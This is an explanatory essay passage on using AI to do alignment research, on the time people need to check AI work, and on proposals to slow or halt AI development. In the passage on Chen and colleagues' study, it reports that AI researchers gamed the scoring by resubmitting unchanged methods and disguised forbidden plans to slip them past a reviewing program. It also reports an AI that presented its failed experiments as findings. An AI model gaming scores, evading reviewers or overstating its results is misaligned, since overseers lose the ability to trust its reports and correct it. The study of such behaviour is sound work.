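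Chen and colleagues scored a method on three to five tests of the behaviour. On each test, they measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the method had closed:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

If a method raises a model's score from 60% to 80%, it has closed half of the gap to 100%. To combine the results of *n* tests, they multiplied the fractions closed on each test and took the *n*th root. Closing 90% of the gap on two tests and none on a third therefore gives a combined score of zero, so an AI researcher could not do well by perfecting the model on one test and ignoring another. They also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

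For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model on a test that the AI researchers had never seen. Methods chosen for further trials worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and almost always reduced the bad behaviour in longer simulated conversations. This is good evidence that the methods changed how the models behave, at least in situations somewhat like the tests.

Twenty-eight people with safety research experience also proposed methods for seven of the ten failures. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people had up to eight hours to write down an idea and no chance to test and improve it. The AIs' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues say that this was not a direct comparison, and conclude only that AIs can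 supply many promising methods for people to refine. The AIs cost about $4 an hour, while the people received $150.

The AI researchers sometimes cheated. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods the AIs proposed, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an AI resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. A few AIs tried to get a forbidden plan past the program that reviewed it by disguising the plan. The true figure could be higher, because Claude Opus 4.8 was also the model that confirmed the cheating, and it may share the researchers' blind spots.

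Every AI had to write a short paper describing its method before it saw any results. Reading all 1,601 papers at one hour each would take one person about forty working weeks. People could skip most of them because test results showed which methods to look at, but there are no such results for a failure that nobody has thought to test for. Chen and colleagues list unknown failures as a problem for future work. The study has a broader title on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but "well-characterized" in the paper's title describes the result better.

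In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on a simulated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This trial comes closer to Leike's plan because the AI being trained was slightly more capable than the one training it. However, Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve the score on that same audit.

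### Two papers that the experts rejected

AI has done much worse on research without a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. One was about the personalities that language models take on, and the other was about detecting when a model's data have changed. For each question, the AI had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and extra money for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the AI's papers as they would conference submissions.

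They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The AI had done all the engineering almost without help. It surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computer systems and ran hundreds of experiments. It began with ideas much like the authors' own, but it tried them on small or artificial datasets, gave up on the ambitious ones within ten hours and presented the failures as findings. One author called its main inference "a huge leap". In the personality study, the AI had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

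The AI also had its drafts reviewed by a copy of itself and outside AI tools. The copy never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and the reviewers identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. The AI responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims when it needed to start again. The reviews also mixed important objections with many trivial ones, and the AI gave them similar weight.

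The AI reviewers could recognise bad research, but both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one. A reviewer that rejects everything never approves a bad theory, but it is no use to people who need to know which theory to act on.

The study is also limited because it covers only two questions, and because the reviewers had their own answers in mind and knew that an AI had written the papers. A repeat of one study with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, so the problem was probably not specific to Claude. Better models may overcome it. For now, the two experiments fit Carlsmith's distinction well, since the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded when it had a score to improve and failed when it had to decide for itself what would count as an answer.

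### What the laboratories report

AI companies also make claims about how much research their systems do. Kirgis and colleagues mention that in July 2026 OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. They add that the 81-page document OpenAI published about the model does not mention this contribution. The claim may well be true, but outsiders cannot easily find out what the AI did or how OpenAI estimated the time saved.

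The share of research that AI does is also a poor guide to how fast the research goes. If an AI did 80% of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would finish five times sooner. To make it 1,200 times faster, as the 2013 argument requires, people's share would have to fall below 0.1%. Dai's remark about minimal monitoring was therefore correct even if the AIs take no time at all, because every hour spent waiting for a human check adds an hour to the project.

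### AI researchers and the climate theory

The governments in the thirty-day example could ask a team of AI researchers to check the climate theory. At 1,200 times human speed, the team could do two years of thinking in less than 15 hours. But if nine months of the scientists' two-year check would be spent waiting for new ocean measurements, the AIs would also have to wait nine months, unless they found older data that served the same purpose.

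If the AIs approved the climate theory in time, the governments would need to know how far to trust that approval. Scientists could have tested the AIs in advance on twenty theories whose faults were discovered only after the AIs' training had ended, mixed with others that had held up. Suppose the AIs rejected 19 of the twenty faulty theories and approved all the sound ones. If they are as reliable on the climate theory, their approval would raise the probability that it is right from 90% to about 99.4%. That is high enough to justify acting on the theory if the possible loss is 99 times the gain, but not if it is 999 times.

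A test of twenty theories is also small. AIs that catch only 80% of faulty theories would do at least this well about 7% of the time, and their approval would raise the probability to only about 98%. The governments should choose AIs from a different developer, as with an opponent in a debate. They can't use this kind of test to check an AI's judgement that harming some regions is acceptable for the sake of others, because scientists have no list of moral theories that later turned out to be false.

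The governments would gain more from AI research finished long before the emergency. Suppose 100 AIs had spent fifteen days producing 5,000 researcher-years of work on how to tell when an AI's reasoning is reliable. If they had finished ten years before the climate AI gave its warning, fifty people could have checked all of the work by then. With only one year, they could have checked a tenth of it.

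## Gaining more time for people to check

As well as finding faster ways to check an AI's work, people could try to get more time to do the checking. They could put off building a Friendly AI until they are better at the task, or slow down everyone who is building AI that isn't Friendly.

### Smarter people first

Wei Dai wanted people to become considerably more intelligent before anyone tried to build a Friendly AI. His basic reason, given in the early post *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies*, was that there must be some level of intelligence below which a team has almost no chance of succeeding. He thought people were only just clever enough to build an unfriendly superintelligence, and that it would be surprising if building a Friendly one, which is harder, took no more intelligence.

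He suggested cloning exceptionally gifted people, or selecting embryos by their genes, to produce many more people as able as the mathematician John von Neumann. Everyone else would try to delay significant work on AI until those people grew up.

In the discussion of *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”*, Dai said he thought this was the easier project because it consists mostly of ordinary science and engineering, which a government can speed up by paying more laboratories to work side by side. The scientists also don't have to succeed the first time. If one method of choosing embryos doesn't raise intelligence, they can try another, whereas a failed attempt at a Friendly AI might leave no chance to try again.

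Smarter people might also check an AI's reasoning faster. Scientists working 25 times as fast as today's could check the climate theory in 29 days, but nobody knows whether embryo selection could produce a gain close to that.

One reader objected that people build things with accumulated knowledge as well as intelligence. A less intelligent species might take much longer to get from windmills to space shuttles, the reader argued, but it would probably get there if its science survived. Dai replied that he was assuming a limited time, a hundred years at most. He also suspected that below a certain level of ability, people could never have learned the mathematics needed to build a space shuttle.

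The more serious objection is that AI may arrive first. Yudkowsky compared enhancing a human brain to inflating a bird until it is as big as an airliner. If building the airliner is easier, he wrote, "the wait could be fatal". Children take a long time to become researchers. In autumn 2023, most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll on when AGI would arrive, and their median forecast was nine years. On that forecast, an embryo chosen at the time of the poll would be about eight years old when AGI arrived.

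Dai answered that a Friendly AI would probably come too late as well, since it must be at least as hard to build as an unfriendly one. The difficulty of enhancing people doesn't depend on the difficulty of building AI, so enhancement might turn out to be easy. That is a fair point about the research, but enhanced children would still take just as long to grow up.

Emulating brains in software would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Dai had also once suggested waiting for emulation. Somebody pointed out that crude copies, or AIs loosely modelled on the brain, would probably arrive before accurate copies, and Dai found this fairly convincing. A crude copy of a kind person might keep her abilities but lose her kindness. Another reader agreed that waiting for emulation was risky in many ways, but said he could see no realistic plan without it.

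More intelligent people might also build AI sooner. Dai expected them to see the danger more clearly and to be less tempted to save effort on safety. Von Neumann's career gives some reason to doubt this, since he helped design the atomic bomb.

Yudkowsky has nevertheless come to agree with much of Dai's view. MIRI (2024) reported in its *Mission and Strategy Update* that he and Soares now think people should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of ability. They would rather have people enhance themselves first, for example through brain emulation, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. This plan requires that nobody build a superintelligence for decades, so it depends on somebody stopping or greatly slowing AI development.

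### A race between two kinds of research

The researcher Justin Shovelain had circulated his own argument for enhancing people first. He later helped build a simple model of the alternative, doing the safety research quickly enough. *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects*, by Gooen and Shovelain, starts from two quantities. *G* is the amount of research still needed before someone can build an AGI of any kind, and *F* is the amount still needed before someone can build a friendly one. They assume that if the research for *G* finishes before the research for *F*, the result will be an unfriendly AI.

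Safety research often helps people build AI in general. Gooen and Shovelain define a project's leakage ratio as the general AI research it produces divided by the safety research it produces. A project improves the situation only if this ratio is below *G*/*F*.

In their example, *G* is 200 units and *F* is 2,000, so the limit is 0.1. Suppose a paper adds 60 units of safety research and 10 units of general research, a leakage ratio of about 0.17. Before the paper, 10 units of safety research remained to be done for every unit of general research. Afterwards the figure is 1,940/190, or 10.2, so the paper has made things slightly worse. If it had added 110 units of safety research and the same 10 of general research, the figure would have fallen to 9.9.

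The model can also show how fast a safety project has to work. Let *E* be the general research that the rest of the world does each year, *R* the project's safety research each year, and *l* its leakage ratio. The project finishes its own work in *F*/*R* years. The world can build an AGI in *G*/(*E* + *lR*) years, because the leaks add to everyone else's work. If nobody else does much safety research, the project finishes first only if

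*R* > *fE* / (1 − *fl*), where *f* = *F*/*G*.

Suppose the rest of the world does 10 units a year. The table shows the rate at which the two kinds of research would finish at the same time. The project has to beat that rate.

| Leakage ratio | Safety research needed per year | General research per year, including leaks | Years until both finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 200 | 20 | 10 |
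| 0.09 | 1,000 | 100 | 2 |

With a leakage ratio of 0.1 or more, no amount of effort is enough. Even a project that leaks nothing must do ten times as much research as everyone else combined, which Gooen and Shovelain admit is a bit depressing. But they note that researchers can share risky results among themselves without publishing them, and that safety research might need less work than people expect.

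Their model leaves out the time people need for checking. Suppose people can rely only on safety research that they have checked, and can check 50 units a year. Checking the 2,000 units then takes 40 years, however fast AIs produce them. Even without leaks, people would have to keep the rest of the world's research below 5 units a year to win the race. If they could stop that research altogether, any project with a leakage ratio under 0.1 would finish first, however slowly it worked.

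Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and Gooen and Shovelain did not try to. The assumption that an AGI is either friendly or unfriendly from the moment somebody builds it is also doubtful. One participant in the discussion of the paper hoped it was false, because people might still make an AGI friendly if they had a long time to work on it as it developed. Another thought that safety research might mostly consist of showing how to turn an ordinary AGI into a friendly one. A careful group would then need to develop powerful AI itself, in secret. Someone replied that these would be the most dangerous secrets of all time, and doubted that anyone could keep them for more than about twenty years.

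### Work that speeds up both

Christiano judged such work by how much time it gains. Suppose a discovery makes AI arrive one year sooner but makes serious safety research begin two years sooner, so that safety researchers have one more year before AI arrives. In the discussion of *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, he tentatively counted this as an improvement. He would have been much more confident if the discovery had sped up the start of safety research by ten times as much as it sped up AI. He had once accepted a ratio of 1.1 to 1, until a short conversation persuaded him to require a higher one.

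Christiano thought Dai would reject such a discovery at any ratio, because Dai considered the safety work almost certain to fail. Dai said this was not his argument. He expected AI to advance in sudden steps, each with a new design that needed new safety work, so researchers could do little of it in advance. Developers who care little about the long term would use each new AI at once, leaving more careful developers always behind. Since AIs are easy to copy, even a short delay could make the careful developers miss out on most of the new wealth.

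Suppose a new design appears every six months and a careful company spends three months making each one safe. Half the time, its rivals will have a better AI. Starting safety research two years earlier would not help if the research has to wait for each design. Dai concluded that only a single authority with power over the whole world could prevent this.

Christiano agreed that such an authority, together with slow progress, would make any dangerous technology easier to handle. But he said the same argument could have been made about early explosives, and people got through that period without a world government. Their disagreement depends largely on how much safety work carries over from one design to the next. The training methods that AIs devised for small language models also worked on larger ones. This supports Christiano's view, although the larger models did not need a new kind of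 safety research.

Dai applied his criticism to MIRI too. He thought its mathematical work on decision-making and self-trust would help anyone building AI and so bring the deadline closer. Another participant doubted this, because work on keeping an AI's goals stable does little to make the AI more intelligent. Dai also suggested that people who wanted to work on Friendly AI could choose subjects such as ethics and metaphilosophy, which help with safety and very little else.

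### From building a Friendly AI to calling for a halt

The institute that became MIRI originally aimed to bring about superhuman AI as fast as possible. Yudkowsky and the two donors who founded it with him assumed that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. Yudkowsky later decided this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute began working on how to make AI friendly.

From 2013, MIRI concentrated on mathematical research that it hoped would help prove a design safe. In 2017 it added a second programme with much more engineering, but by the end of 2020 Soares wrote that this programme had largely failed. MIRI spent the next two years looking for another plan, and in 2023 it made government policy and public communication its main work.

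MIRI gave two reasons for the change. It had become less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because GPT-4 and its predecessor were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. It had also found politicians and the public more willing to listen than it had thought. Even so, it considered its policy work very unlikely to save the world, and chose it because every other plan seemed worse. In its December update, MIRI (2024) called an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended research on the most advanced AI systems.

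MIRI wants the halt to last until people understand AI far better and can keep it away from careless or malicious users. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) says this could take "a very long time". If governments will not agree to a halt now, MIRI wants them to build an "off switch", meaning the laws and technical means to impose a halt quickly later.

Somebody would also have to decide when the halt could end, and MIRI acknowledges that regulators may find this hard. One possible test is a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe for a particular use, with evidence for each step. In a safety case for a bridge, engineers might argue that it will carry 40-tonne lorries, using the strength of the steel and the results of load tests as evidence. A regulator can ask for such an argument before a company trains its next AI, so that slow checking delays the company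 instead of cutting the check short. But the regulator still has to judge the argument, and a safety case for a superintelligence could contain the same unchecked theories and missing evidence as any other proof or plan.

Some people close to MIRI disagreed with its change of course. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, thought it could contribute more through research in the longer run. One reader of the update estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to the core of the problem, so their lack of success is weak evidence that it is hopeless. In the late nineteenth century, physicists spent decades looking for the ether, a substance they believed carried light, before Einstein showed within a single year how to do without it. A similar change of ideas could happen in alignment, but nobody can count on it happening by a deadline.

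### Slowing down in 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, also asked for more time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that companies must slow how fast they make AI more capable, so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. He was not asking for a halt, and he expected progress to seem fast even after the slowdown.

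According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he had changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He thought that "even an extra year or two" before AI became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time for alignment. He proposed the following steps:

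1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. They check whether the company follows the safety practices it claims to follow, including during training.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, because the law restricts what competitors may agree on.
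3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed with Amodei and said his company would also admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI also supported the call, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports his view that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new abilities from the public. Withholding them would give people more time to check an AI before millions of customers use it, but would do less to prevent accidents during a company's own tests, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

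The US and Chinese governments, whose agreement matters most, showed little interest in a slowdown. The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected one, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and listed what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily. He argued that the probability of disaster from AI depends on how people build and govern it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts that careful work solves most problems with today's systems, but doubts that it will be enough for superintelligence. He also objects that Anthropic is itself racing to build superintelligence,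 which encourages others to race, and considers its safety standards far too low for that. Outside evaluators could establish whether Anthropic meets its standards, but that would not show whether the standards are good enough.

### What a delay costs

If AI would save lives, delaying it means more people die. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If its cures would save 20 million people a year, a two-year delay would mean 40 million more deaths, about 0.5% of the eight billion people now alive. For someone who counts only people now alive, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than half a percentage point, so they should oppose it if they think the total risk is smaller than that. Someone who also counts future generations would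 accept a much longer delay.

However, the delay has to lower the risk, which time alone does not do. Two more years would let scientists finish checking the climate theory, but might not settle a moral question. For alignment research, Amodei has a reasonable reply, which is that current models are a rich source of evidence about how to build AI well and what can go wrong. Researchers can study those models during a slowdown. They might learn less during a complete halt that began before anyone had built a model worth studying.

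Rivals may also use the time to catch up. If a company is nine months ahead of a less careful rival and stops for a year, the rival will be ahead when it resumes. Amodei therefore insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports restrictions on selling China advanced chips. Under that condition, a slowdown that China does not join can last only about as long as the American lead.

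Some writers think people exaggerate the danger from rivals. According to *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, safety measures affect the race so little that their effect might even be positive. That may be true of extra tests before a release, but it may not hold for a halt of several years. Leonard Dung and a co-author go further in *Against Racing to AGI*, arguing that powerful countries have no selfish reason to race. They think supporters of racing underestimate the risks, overestimate what the winner would gain and neglect the alternatives. If they are right, governments could slow down without sacrificing their own interests, but each would still have to believe that the others agreed.

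### Deadlines that people cannot negotiate

Agreements can postpone a deadline only if people created it. Suppose the governments in the thirty-day example face no natural deadline, but another country, on the advice of its own AI, plans to start a rival intervention in thirty days. The governments could offer that country a treaty under which nobody starts an intervention for two years, which would give the scientists time to finish their check. Each side could watch for cheating, because a planetary-scale intervention is much harder to hide than a computer program.

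In the original example, the climate sets the deadline, and no treaty can change when the ocean currents fail. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that rapid progress in AI will bring some challenges before people have an aligned superintelligence to help with them, and will leave little time to deliberate. Slowing AI progress would spread those challenges out, but would not help with a danger that exists whether or not anyone builds AI.

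Slowing AI could even make a natural deadline harder to meet. Suppose that without a slowdown, the AI would finish its theory three years before the last possible date for the intervention. The scientists could complete their two-year check with a year to spare. If a slowdown delays the AI by two years, they have only one year left to check the theory. They would then be better off only if they had used the slowdown to find ways to check it in less than half the time.

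People can sometimes postpone a natural deadline by physical means, as a town does when it piles sandbags along a rising river. If established science offered a reversible way to cool the planet slightly and delay the collapse by two years, the governments could use it while the scientists worked. The governments would need good evidence that the cooling would delay the collapse, from a source other than the AI's unchecked theory.
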